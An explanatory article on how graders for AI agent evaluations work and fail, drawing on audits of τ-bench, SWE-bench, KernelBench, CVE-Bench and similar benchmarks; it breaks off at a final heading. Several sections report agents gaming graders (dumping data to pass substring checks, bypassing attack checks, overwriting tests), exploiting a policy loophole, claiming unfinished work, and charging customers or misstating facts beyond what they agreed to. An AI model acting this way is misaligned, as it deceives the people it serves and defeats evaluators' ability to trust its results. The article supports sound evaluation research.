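# Graders for AI agent evaluations: grading results, reference solutions, resistance to bypassing, and calibration against human judgement

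## What a grader is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate computers. In an agent evaluation, developers give the agent a job in a working environment, such as a copy of a shop's order system, and then score what it did. The grader is the code, language model or person that assigns the score.

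An agent's work is harder to grade than a multiple-choice exam, where each answer either matches the key or doesn't. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The test includes an environment and tools as well as a question, and the result has no fixed form. It can be a reply, a patch to a program, an edited file, or all of them at once. Whoever builds the grader has to decide which of these to check and what counts as success, and a published score is only as good as those decisions.

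### One refund, from prompt to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, outlines a support task in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. To add some invented detail, suppose the customer paid $60 for a kettle that arrived cracked, and the shop's policy allows a full refund within 30 days.

The *task* is the test, with its fixed inputs (the complaint, the order on file, the policy, the tools the agent may call) and its criteria for success. The *harness* is the software that runs the task. It loads a fresh copy of the shop's database, gives the agent its instructions and tools, and opens the conversation, often with a second language model playing the customer. Engineers also use "harness" for the software around a model that turns it into an agent, but "scaffold" is a clearer name for that. Every score measures the model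 and its scaffold together.

The agent asks for the order number, verifies the customer's identity, looks up the refund policy and calls the refund tool for $60. The refund call changes the environment by adding a row to the database's table of refunds. The agent then sends a confirmation, apologises for the kettle and marks the support ticket resolved. One such attempt at a task is called a *trial*. A language model's output varies from run to run, so developers usually run several trials of each task.

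A grader can examine a trial's *transcript* and its *outcome*. The transcript is the full record, including every message, tool call and intermediate result, and the final answer. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. If an agent says "your refund is on its way" without calling the refund tool, the transcript contains that sentence but the refunds table has no row for the refund. Sierra publishes the τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks (sets of tasks). In the banking tasks of its *𝜏³-Bench*, an agent succeeds by making the correct changes to the database, however convincing or clumsy the conversation sounds.

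Anthropic's sketch attaches four graders to the refund task.

| Grader | Kind | Reads | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | Code | Outcome | The ticket's status is "resolved" and the refund's status is "processed" |
| Tool-call check | Code | Transcript | The agent verified identity, processed a refund of at most $100 and sent a confirmation |
| Turn limit | Code | Transcript | The conversation took no more than ten turns |
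| Rubric | Language model | Transcript | The agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up |

Anthropic lists this many graders to show the range, and says a coding evaluation typically needs only tests and one rubric. The harness then turns the verdicts into a score. It can require a pass from every grader, weight the graders and set a threshold for the total, or combine the two methods. Finally, it aggregates the results across trials and tasks into the number people quote.

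### Code, language models and people

A grader written as code checks a condition that a programmer can state exactly, such as whether the refunds table has a row marked "processed" or whether the repaired program passes its tests. Code is fast and cheap to run, it generally gives the same verdict on the same evidence, and an engineer can find out why it went wrong. But it is rigid. If the shop's payment system marks card refunds "pending" until the bank settles them, a check for "processed" fails an agent that did everything right. Anthropic reports a similar error in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results, where the grader penalised the answer "96.12" because the key read "96.124991…".

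Some qualities of a refund conversation, such as whether the agent explained itself clearly, can't be checked with an exact condition like a string match. To grade them, developers use a *judge*, a language model that receives the transcript or the agent's final product along with written criteria. A judge can score an answer against a rubric, compare two answers, or compare an answer with a reference. It can handle free-form text and good answers that nobody foresaw, and it can grade far more transcripts than a human team could. But the same judge may give different verdicts on the same transcript, it costs more than code, and nobody knows how accurate it is until people have graded some of the same trials.

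People can also notice things that nobody put in the rubric. A support manager who reads the kettle transcript might spot that the agent promised a discount the shop doesn't offer. Anthropic calls human grading the gold standard, but this assumes that human graders agree with one another. Human graders are slow and expensive, and many tasks need experts, so they mostly grade samples, and developers use those grades to check the judges.

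Anthropic advises using code wherever possible, adding a judge where the task needs one, and using human graders sparingly, for validation. In the refund task, that means using a database check to verify the refund and a judge to grade the tone.

### Where the idea comes from

Software testers had this problem long before AI agents. A computer can run a program on a thousand inputs without help, but it is hard to know the right output for each. A *test oracle*, a term William Howden introduced in 1978, is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed the research since then and found that automating the oracle had received much less attention than other parts of test automation, such as generating inputs. They write that where no automatic oracle is good enough, the last resort is a person,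 who may know expectations and norms missing from the specification.

AI researchers adopted a version of this when they began to score models on writing code. The usual method had been to compare the text of a model's program with that of a reference program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that a huge number of different programs do the same thing. They also found that incorrect programs often had a higher text-overlap score than correct ones. Their benchmark, HumanEval, runs the code instead. It has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program counts as correct if it passes the tests. They credit the idea to earlier work on translating code, and add that human developers also judge code this way.

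Graders used to check a single function, but with agents they have to check an environment and a conversation. Developers already had tests, judges and human review by January 2026, when Anthropic described them as three kinds of grader for agents and gave the strengths and weaknesses of each.

### False passes and false fails

A *false pass* is a failed trial that the grader passes, and a *false fail* is a successful trial that it fails. If the agent writes "your refund is on its way" without having called the refund tool, and the only grader is a judge that sees just what the customer sees, the likely result is a false pass. The "pending" card refund is an example of a false fail.

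Both terms presuppose a right answer that exists apart from the grader. Barr and colleagues make this explicit with an imaginary oracle, G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict. Write D for the real grader and a for what happened in a trial. Then:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a). Whatever passes is truly correct, so there are no false passes.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a). Whatever is truly correct passes, so there are no false fails.

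A grader can easily be either sound or complete, since one that fails every trial is sound and one that passes every trial is complete. Barr and colleagues note that, in general, an oracle cannot be both, and nobody has access to the ground truth G outside the most trivial cases.

For the refund task, G is partly a matter of choice. A customer who types in fragments may need eleven turns, and the trial then fails for exceeding the turn limit even though the money arrived. That is a false fail if the shop only cares about the refund, but a correct verdict if the shop has promised its customers quick service. Whoever writes the task has to decide this before anyone can count the grader's errors.

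Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average and so go unnoticed. Imagine 100 trials in which the agent truly succeeds 60 times. The grader fails 6 of the 60 successes and passes 6 of the 40 failures. The reported score is 60%, exactly right, with twelve wrong verdicts inside it. Now a better agent comes along and truly succeeds 80 times. At the same error rates the grader fails 8 of the successes and passes 3 of the 20 failures, for a score of 75%. A real gain of 20 points shows up as 15. (The grader here passes 90% of true successes, which is its sensitivity, and fails 85% of true failures, which is its specificity.)

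That example assumes the errors affect both agents equally, which may not be true. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. The tasks told agents to aim for a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. A grader with that fault can rank two agents in the wrong order.

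### Task validity and outcome validity

Even if a grader gives the correct verdict on every trial, the score can mislead, because the task may not test the intended ability. Zhu and colleagues therefore set two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. *Outcome validity* means that the evaluation result correctly indicates whether the agent did the task. Together, they imply that an agent passes if and only if it has the ability. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a later benchmark that tests agents on scientific visualisation, uses both conditions to defend its scores. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) restate the "only if" half of task validity: a score supports a claim about a capability only when the agent needs that capability to succeed.

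A shortcut can make a task invalid. If the customer in the kettle example had bought it ten months ago, the policy would forbid a refund, and the correct outcome would be an unchanged database. An agent that answers every message with an empty reply would then pass without using the policy at all. Zhu and colleagues found this problem in τ-bench, where 38% of the airline tasks ask for something the policy forbids. A do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent running on GPT-4o. Anthropic recommends that developers test both cases where an agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. This limits a do-nothing agent's overall score, but the agent would still pass the cases where it shouldn't act unless the grader also checks for a proper refusal.

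The opposite fault is a task that a capable agent cannot reliably solve. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file asks for the money "back on my credit card", and the answer key, which holds the expected final state, names one of them. If the simulated customer has no further information to give, even an excellent agent has to guess. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap in τ-bench's retail tasks, where the instruction was to pay with "the credit card" and the customer had several. The $100 ceiling in Anthropic's sketch could cause a similar problem. If the policy that the agent can read never mentions a ceiling, an agent that refunds a $120 order in full fails despite following every instruction. Anthropic's own rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description.

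Outcome validity concerns the verdict. If the agent refunded only $5 on the $60 kettle, the four graders in the table could miss the error. Every grader written as code would pass it, because the refund's status is "processed", the amount is below $100, and the agent verified identity, sent a confirmation and finished in time. Only the judge might catch the mistake, if it checks the refund against the policy, under which the customer was due a full refund. The sketch is an illustration that Anthropic doesn't present as a finished test, but the gap is easy to leave. Checking the amount and the order number would close it. Zhu and colleagues would also have the grader check parts of the database that the agent had no reason to change, in case it refunded a second order.

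A grader can also fail an agent that correctly follows the policy if the answer key is wrong. In one τ-bench airline task that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, the key required the agent to issue a $150 compensation certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation of the booking, and the customer wanted neither. In a retail task, the key required exchanging an item for the identical item, which the policy also prohibited.

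The two conditions are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Zhu and colleagues present the do-nothing agent as a breach of task validity in one place and count it against their outcome checks in another. Both readings can be defended, depending on what counts as success. If the agent only has to leave the database unchanged, the grader is right and the task is too easy. If it also has to tell the customer no and explain why, the task is fine but the grader checks only half of it. Wrong answer keys are also hard to classify, because checking the key is on the task-validity list even though a wrong key produces a wrong verdict on a trial. For someone repairing a benchmark, finding the fault probably matters more than classifying it.

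Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page reports known problems with grading or task specification in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original τ-bench airline set, and Sierra has since made a broad set of corrections to the benchmark. An agent may also find a gap in the grading during a trial and use it to pass without doing the task, which researchers call bypassing or reward hacking. Anthropic's staff do not trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts, since a transcript can show whether a failed agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. However, someone who read only the failures would miss the $5 refund, because it would be graded as a pass.

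## Why graders check the result rather than the steps

An agent can report that it finished a job when it didn't, as with the promised refund that had no row in the refunds table, so graders usually check the environment instead. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly claim success, uses trials from τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because τ2-bench determines success from the database, regardless of what the agent wrote. Web pages can also be misleading, so when a task involves placing an order, WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks for the order in the site's records rather than relying on a confirmation page.

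Reading the database at the end catches failures that a grader would miss if it looked for a call to the booking tool instead. The call may have returned an error, or the agent may have cancelled the booking two steps later.

### Valid routes that nobody foresaw

Suppose the developer of the kettle task writes down a reference path: find the order, verify the customer, read the refund policy, issue the refund, send the confirmation. The strictest grader passes a trial only if the agent made exactly these calls in this order. It would fail an agent that read the policy first, even though the customer got the same $60 refund.

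Much of the variation between trials is similarly harmless. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system that generates practice environments for tool-using agents, gives the example of independent read-only calls, which an agent can make in any order. Some settings, such as the maximum number of search results, can also differ without affecting the job. Anthropic calls checks on the order of tool calls "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate.

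Looser matching helps a little. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), which covers agents that operate software through its screens, describes a method that passes a trial if all the reference steps appear in the right order, with any number of other steps in between. This allows detours, but an agent that takes a different route still fails. The survey reports that such methods often produce many false fails in realistic use, since annotators usually record one path and can't list every possible one. Human graders often find more successes in the same trials.

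Researchers state this problem more often than they measure it. *DynSTEER* (2026), for example, argues that comparison with a single path penalises legitimate exploration. The closest to a measurement is *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which uses a much more permissive reference. It draws on a coding agent's trials on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software and pass if the repaired program passes its tests. For each task, the researchers merged at least five passing trials into a graph, with shared opening steps as one trunk, different strategies as branches, and equivalent search commands counted as the same step. They then scored other trials from 0 to 100 on how well each fitted the graph and how steadily it moved from exploring to editing to testing.

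Sahoo and colleagues chose the score's weights to best separate passing from failing trials on a pilot set of 278. Even on that set, a passing trial outscored a failing one only about three times in four (an AUROC of 0.755, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Besides its fitted weights, this score had several good routes to compare with, so a grader with only one route would probably do worse.

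Comparing a failed trial with a reference path is still useful for finding where it went wrong. *GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on mapping software, groups tools by function and reports the share of the reference operations that the agent performed. If R is the set of operations in the reference and A is the set the agent performed, the share is |R ∩ A| / |R|, so an agent that performed four of five gets 0.8. This number is a diagnostic and doesn't count towards the score. *AuditKIT* (2026), a software tool for evaluating models and agents, lets developers list several valid routes and compares each trial with the one that fits best. Because the tool chooses the route after the trial, the result is optimistic and is not independent evidence of success, according to the tool's description.

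### What the final state leaves out

Grading the result works only if the final state contains everything that matters, and often it doesn't. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, explain why with a simple model. They sort an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages. Write E(t) for the state of the environment at step t, W(t) for a write, and T for the rule by which the environment updates. Then:

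E(t+1) = T(E(t), W(t))

Reads and messages don't appear in the formula because they don't change the environment. Two trials that make the same writes therefore get the same verdict from a check of the final state, whatever the agent looked up or told the customer.

Verifying a customer's identity usually means reading data without changing it. In the kettle task, an agent that refunds anyone who can quote an order number therefore produces the same row in the refunds table as an agent that verified the customer first. The difference matters a great deal to the shop, but it appears only in the transcript.

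Cao and colleagues at the travel-technology company Amadeus found many cases of this kind in τ-bench's airline tasks. In one, an agent running on Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed, but the agent then made a change that cost $209. The policy required explicit confirmation before any charge, and the customer had agreed only to $69. The trial still passed because the final database matched the answer key, with the right cabin, the right passenger and three checked bags. In another trial, a customer asked for a refund to a travel certificate. When the system rejected the certificate, an agent running on Kimi-K2-Thinking switched to the customer's gift card without asking. This trial also passed, because the answer key happened to name the gift card.

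An agent can also do damage that the grader doesn't check for. The simple case is an extra write to the database, such as a second refund, but damage can also occur outside the database. In one airline task, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as Gold. The trial passed because the database hadn't changed, although the colleague might well have paid her compensation that she wasn't entitled to.

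Agents also sometimes pass by luck. A simulated customer with a non-refundable ticket pressed Mistral-Large-3 to cancel it, and the agent offered to do so and to add a $100 certificate, both against policy. The customer ended the conversation before the agent did either, so the agent passed because the database was unchanged, as the answer key expected.

Luck is harder to define when an agent writes code. Sahoo and colleagues label 122 of 1,136 passing trials (10.7%) "Lucky Passes", and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. In these trials the agent repeated failed edits, broke things it had already fixed, skipped testing, or worked in a confused order. A trial gets the label if it scores below 47 on a version of their 0–100 scale, which doesn't mean that the patch was wrong. Human programmers also fix bugs by trial and error. The figure could even be an argument against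 grading the process, since a grader that required 47 points would have failed 122 trials whose patches passed the tests.

The right reading depends on what the developer wants to know. The tests are better evidence than the agent's steps of whether this patch works. Sahoo and colleagues are more concerned with how the agent will behave later, in a larger program where tests are expensive or mistakes are permanent. Their worry is reasonable, but confirming it would require showing that agents with many lucky passes fail more often in those conditions.

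### Wider checks and explicit conditions

Zhu and colleagues advise checking more of the environment to catch damage outside the part a grader already checks. But a grader that compares the whole database with the expected one will also fail an agent for any legitimate change that the task's author didn't anticipate.

Cao and colleagues describe an airline task where this nearly happened. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket in basic economy, the cheapest class. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change the flight or add insurance. It then offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed, and she accepted. The simulator ended the conversation in that same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking. The trial passed, but with one more turn the agent would have changed the database and failed, even though the task's written criteria only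 prohibited cancelling or changing the old reservation. A wide check therefore needs someone to anticipate and list the changes that are allowed but not required.

To catch skipped procedures, a grader can make the essential step a condition for passing. Anthropic's refund sketch, for example, requires a call to the identity-verification tool. This differs from the step-checking that Anthropic warns against, because the shop would object to a refund without verification even if the money reached the right person. It wouldn't care whether the agent read the policy before or after looking up the order. A step belongs in the pass conditions if the person who set the task would object to the same result without it.

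Sometimes the order of steps is part of the constraint. If the grader only checks that the verification and refund calls both appear in the transcript, an agent that issues the refund first and verifies afterwards will pass. The grader should check that verification succeeded before the refund.

Anthropic's sketch of a coding task is harder to defend by this standard. The agent has to fix a security flaw in a login system, and one grader requires it to use particular tools to read the files, edit them and run the tests. An agent that did all this through ordinary terminal commands would fail even if it fixed the flaw. Like the refund sketch, though, this one is only meant to show the range of graders.

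The survey of screen-operating agents describes a similar compromise. Annotators mark a few critical states that every valid solution must pass through, and the grader ignores what happens between them. This reduces false fails, provided the marked states are unavoidable.

*EnvFactory* argues that neither the reference steps nor the final database can settle correctness alone, so it trains agents on a weighted sum of the two, minus a penalty for long sequences of calls. That may be good enough for training. In a grader, a weighted sum still takes points off for a valid route that differs from the reference steps, and it can let a good final state make up for a skipped identity check, while an explicit condition avoids both problems.

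### Grading conduct separately

Nobody can write a condition in advance for every form of bad conduct, so developers can grade the transcript separately from the result and report both grades together.

Cao and colleagues did this for three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials of each task. They kept the benchmark's own verdict on the result, then had GPT-5 judge each transcript against the policy and the answer key. The judge checked that the agent followed the policy in its actions, described the policy accurately, reported prices and other data as its tools had returned them, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's stated wishes, and answered direct questions. A trial that passed the benchmark still counted as a pass only if it met all six conditions.

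| Model | Tasks | Passed τ-bench | Passed and met all six conditions | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scores seven points higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking when only results count, but eleven points lower when conduct counts too. A shop that chose its agent by results alone would have picked Mistral-Large-3, which misinformed more customers.

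The 78% figure counts much more than forbidden actions, because the six conditions also cover other faults. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 95% of the flags. By their count, 50 of the 131, or roughly one in six of all airline passes, involved a breach of policy in what the agent did, offered or decided. The others had only different faults, mostly false statements about the policy or about prices and flights. One in six is still a bad rate for an agent that handles other people's money, but it is much lower than the 78% figure suggests.

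The judge is another weak point, because GPT-5 graded its own trials as well as those of the two other models, and came out best. The manual reading covered only flagged passes, so it can't show how many improper passes the judge missed, or whether GPT-5 missed more of its own.

Scoring conduct separately also reveals the opposite case, in which the agent works well but the user gets nothing. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that browse the web and operate software. The judge gives each trial a process score, calculated as the points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page and has no password gets full marks for process and fails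 on the outcome.

Agents often follow a good process but fail the task. On one set of web tasks, the judge credited an agent running on GPT-5 with a good process in 63.5% of trials and a successful outcome in 39.9%. A grader that looked only at the steps would have reported the higher number, though in many of those trials the user didn't get what they had asked for. Human graders also agree less about process than about outcome, which is another reason not to let a process score replace an outcome score.

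Rosset and colleagues count unrequested side effects against both the outcome score and the process score. If the agent buys an unrequested warranty along with the product, it almost always fails on the outcome, and it loses process points depending on how serious the side effect is. Their judge searches the transcript for such actions in a separate pass, because a rubric written before the trial can't list every way a task might go wrong.

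### The flight change that τ2-bench marked as a failure

Grading the result is supposed to leave agents free to find their own solutions, but it failed to do so in a well-known case from τ2-bench. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket asks the agent to change his flights. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark treats refusal as the correct result.

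Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, found another way, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* prints its reasoning. The policy also let all reservations, including basic economy, "change cabin without changing the flights", and it allowed flight changes in the higher cabins. So the agent could upgrade the customer to economy, at extra cost, and then move his flights by two days. The benchmark scored this solution as a failure.

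Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety tests, describes another workaround, in which the agent cancelled the booking and made a new one on the grounds that this wasn't a "modification". Both workarounds persisted across several versions of the model during testing and lowered its score.

This grader accepted only one final result when others were also correct, which is the same kind of flaw as a step-matching grader accepting only one sequence of steps.

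The agent arguably deserved a pass, because the policy permitted each step and was all the agent had to go on. The customer got his new flights, and the airline got a higher fare. In a task from the same family, Cao and colleagues marked Kimi-K2-Thinking down for telling a customer that basic economy "cannot be modified" without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades, the same exception this agent apparently failed for using.

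The argument for failing the agent is that it works for the airline. Airlines sell basic economy cheaply because the passenger gives up the right to change it, and a manager would soon object if a customer-service employee taught every caller the workaround. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the solution "legitimate" but acknowledged that in other settings a clever way around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking. The system card says that the workarounds conflicted with the apparent intent of the policies. It adds that the agent could move the customer back to a lower cabin after the change. The customer would then hold a basic economy ticket with new flights, which the rule was meant to prevent.

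Anthropic's guide defines a good task as one where two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Here they very likely wouldn't agree, so the task was broken and the trial shouldn't count as a pass or a failure. The remedy is to rewrite the policy. When Anthropic added wording that made clear the airline wanted to prevent modifications by any route, the model stopped using the workaround. Under that wording, the correct result is a refusal, and a model that uses a workaround has failed.

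Faults like this one can distort comparisons between models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On Anthropic's corrected version, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet 77.4%. The corrections also covered several other errors in the tasks and their grading, so the loophole explains only part of the change. Anthropic was also repairing a test on which its own new model had done poorly, though it submitted the fixes to the benchmark's authors and advised against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

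If a developer has to grade the old trial as it stands, an upgrade that the customer pays for and keeps should pass. The written policy allowed it, and the agent had no indication that the airline would object. The version that ends with a downgrade is much harder to defend. In both cases, a separate review of the agent's conduct should report the workaround to the airline, which can decide whether to close the loophole.

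## Graders written as code: tests, state checks and answer matching

A grader written as code judges success by conditions that a computer can check, and these depend on the kind of result the agent produces. If the agent repaired a program, the grader runs tests. If it changed a database or a file, the grader compares the final state with an expected one. If it wrote an answer, the grader compares that answer with a key. When the best possible result is unknown, as in a task to make a program faster, the grader measures the agent's work against a baseline.

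### Test suites

Each SWE-bench task gives the agent a bug report from a popular Python project and a copy of the project's code. The agent writes a patch, and the grader applies it, runs the project's tests and returns a pass or a fail. Some of the tests fail before the patch because of the bug (call this set F), and others already pass (set P). Anthropic gives the rule for SWE-bench Verified: a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the existing ones. In symbols:

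pass ⇔ every test in F and every test in P passes after the patch

The tests in F check that the bug is gone, and those in P catch a patch that removes the bug by breaking something else. Neither set can catch a mistake in behaviour that no test covers, so the typical error is a false pass.

Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a charting library whose curve-fitting function mishandled missing values. The project's test used a table in which x and y were missing from the same rows. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists differed in length. The lengths matched on the test's data, so the patch passed, but a user whose table lacked a single y value would get an error instead of a curve. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass without a correct patch on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench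 Verified and 7.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite.

Tests produce false fails when they require something the instructions don't mention. Anthropic describes this problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs that agents do from the command line. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail despite following them.

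A test can also be "flaky", meaning that it gives different results on the same code. The tests in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, contain fixed time limits, so correct work may fail on a slow computer. Requiring every test to pass makes this worse. If a project has 100 tests and each fails at random once in a thousand runs, a correct patch fails about 10% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

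### State comparison

When a task requires the agent to change something, the grader checks the environment after the trial. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text. According to *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), WebArena queries the website's database or looks for particular elements on the page. OSWorld gives the agent a full desktop computer and uses scripts to inspect files, application settings, database contents and parts of the screen.

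Let s be the state before the trial and s′ the state after it. Write R for the part of the state that the task is about, U for the part that must stay unchanged, and C for the set of acceptable results. A careful state check then has this form:

pass ⇔ R(s′) ∈ C and U(s′) = U(s)

In the kettle task, R is the refund record for the cracked kettle, C contains a $60 refund marked either "processed" or "pending", and U is everyone else's orders. If C left out "pending", the grader would wrongly fail agents whose correct refunds were still pending. According to Zhu and colleagues, τ-bench checks the whole database, while WebArena and OSWorld check only the part that the task is about. An OSWorld agent that edited the right file and deleted another could therefore pass.

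C can also be too generous, as in the τ-bench tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing.

A grader can also fail when it checks a trace of the result instead of the result itself. CVE-Bench, built partly by the researchers who did the audit, tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker sends a command that makes a database pause, then infers hidden data from how long the database takes to answer. The grader searched the database's log for that command. But the log records the command even if the database doesn't run it, so agents passed without a working attack.

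Another CVE-Bench attack required the agent to make the application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked whether anything had contacted the server, so the agent could pass by contacting it directly over their shared internal network. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents passed this check consistently in trial runs. Success rates fell by 10% when the researchers blocked direct requests.

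State checks also go out of date. Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and their grading scripts find a button or field by its label in the page's code. After a redesign, the script may look for an element that no longer exists and fail an agent that completed the task.

### Answer matching

For a question with a short answer, the grader compares the agent's reply with a stored key and returns a pass if they match. For example, if a shop manager asks the agent how much the kettle customer was refunded, the key might be "60".

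- Exact matching requires the reply to equal the key. It passes "60" and fails "$60.00", so it tends towards false fails.
- Substring matching looks for the key anywhere in the reply. It passes "$60.00", but also "$160", "I could not refund the $60", and a reply that lists every price in the shop. It tends towards false passes.
- Numeric matching extracts a number a and compares it with the key k, passing the reply if |a − k| ≤ t for some tolerance t. It handles "$60.00" correctly, provided that the program extracts the right number and the developer chose a sensible t.

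*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents on old and new versions of the same sites, combines exact matching with checks for required text, forbidden text, numbers and lists. A reply must pass every check that applies. Checking for forbidden text partly fixes the weakness of substring matching, since the developer can rule out a known wrong answer. Code grades 229 of the benchmark's 231 goals, and a language model judges the rest. On one set of trials, the code and a GPT-5.1 judge agreed 99.87% of the time. This suggests that typos in the answer keys are rare, but both graders could accept the same wrong answer, and only human grading would reveal it.

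Developers can prevent many false fails by stating the required format in the task. Zhu and colleagues treat a reply in the wrong format as a true failure if the instructions specified the format. This is fair, though the task then also tests whether the agent follows formatting instructions.

### Quality measured against a baseline

Some jobs have no single correct result, so the grader measures the agent's product and scores it relative to what others achieved. MLE-bench, for example, gives agents past machine-learning competitions and grades their entries by where they would have placed on the human leaderboard. Such graders typically go wrong when an agent can raise the metric without doing the work better. Zhu and colleagues think a competition ranking resists this fairly well.

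KernelBench measures quality as well as correctness. Agents write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and try to make them faster than an existing version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The grader runs both versions on the same random inputs, a technique called fuzz testing, and compares the outputs. Speed counts only if the outputs match.

Matching outputs on random inputs don't always show that a kernel does the calculation. For example, KernelBench tests the function relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If every x lies between 0 and 1, then x − 2 is always negative and the right output is always zero. KernelBench also tests mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns n numbers into shares that add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n whatever the input.

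KernelBench also varied only the values in its inputs, not their shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues show a kernel that KernelBench graded as correct, even though it can read uninitialized memory when the processor assigns it more threads than there are values.

### The audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues reported most of these faults in an audit published in July 2025. They started with 78 benchmarks that eight leading AI companies had used for models released between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won awards at academic conferences. From those that test agents, they chose ten that had public code and together covered all the main kinds of task and grader. They gave each benchmark one point for every checklist item it satisfied, and ran experiments to confirm and measure the faults they found. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task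 validity, and all ten omitted information that readers need to interpret the scores.

| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Unchanged database counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline and 6% of retail tasks |
| τ-bench | Substring matching accepts a dump of all the data | An agent that outputs everything passes 40% of airline and 9.6% of retail tasks |
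| WebArena | Substring matching ignores extra text; an unvalidated judge accepts empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | Random inputs vary too little | Correctness 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | Log entry taken as proof of an attack | Success 32.5 points too high |

CVE-Bench was a separate case study, not one of the ten. The audit also found that agents could overwrite SWE-Lancer's tests, which is more a security failure than a measurement failure.

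These numbers measure different things. The τ-bench figures show what an agent with no ability could score, so they don't mean a real agent's score was 38 points too high. A good agent would have properly refused many of the impossible requests and deserved those passes.

For KernelBench, Zhu and colleagues took three generated kernels for each task in its first level and had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, look for flaws and write a test for each flaw. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels from one earlier project. The 31 points therefore apply only to that project's kernels, and another system's kernels might do better or worse. Part of the figure also depends on what the task asked for, because a kernel that works on only one input shape is wrong if users need others but arguably correct if the task specified that shape.

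The OSWorld figure is probably closer to a maximum. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%), so an agent could lose 28 percentage points this way only if it had actually completed all 13.

The audit also covers BIRD, a benchmark in which a system translates questions into database queries. The grader runs the system's query and a reference query and compares the results. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one correct query returns both and another correct query returns only one, so a false fail is likely. Some reference queries are simply wrong, 11.65% of them by one earlier check. Zhu and colleagues adjust for this with a formula, where e is the share of wrong keys and p the reported score:

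estimated true score = e + (1 − 2e)p

For the top system, with a reported 74.9%, this gives about 69%. Including sampling error, the system could rank anywhere from first to thirteenth. However, the formula assumes that a wrong key is as likely to turn a failure into a pass as a success into a fail. It seems more plausible that a wrong key fails nearly every system, since an answer would have to contain the same mistake to match it. If no system ever matched a wrong key, the true score would be p/(1 − e), or about 85%. Correcting a score therefore requires knowing in which direction the wrong keys change it, as well as how many there are.

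### Repairs, and the errors that remain

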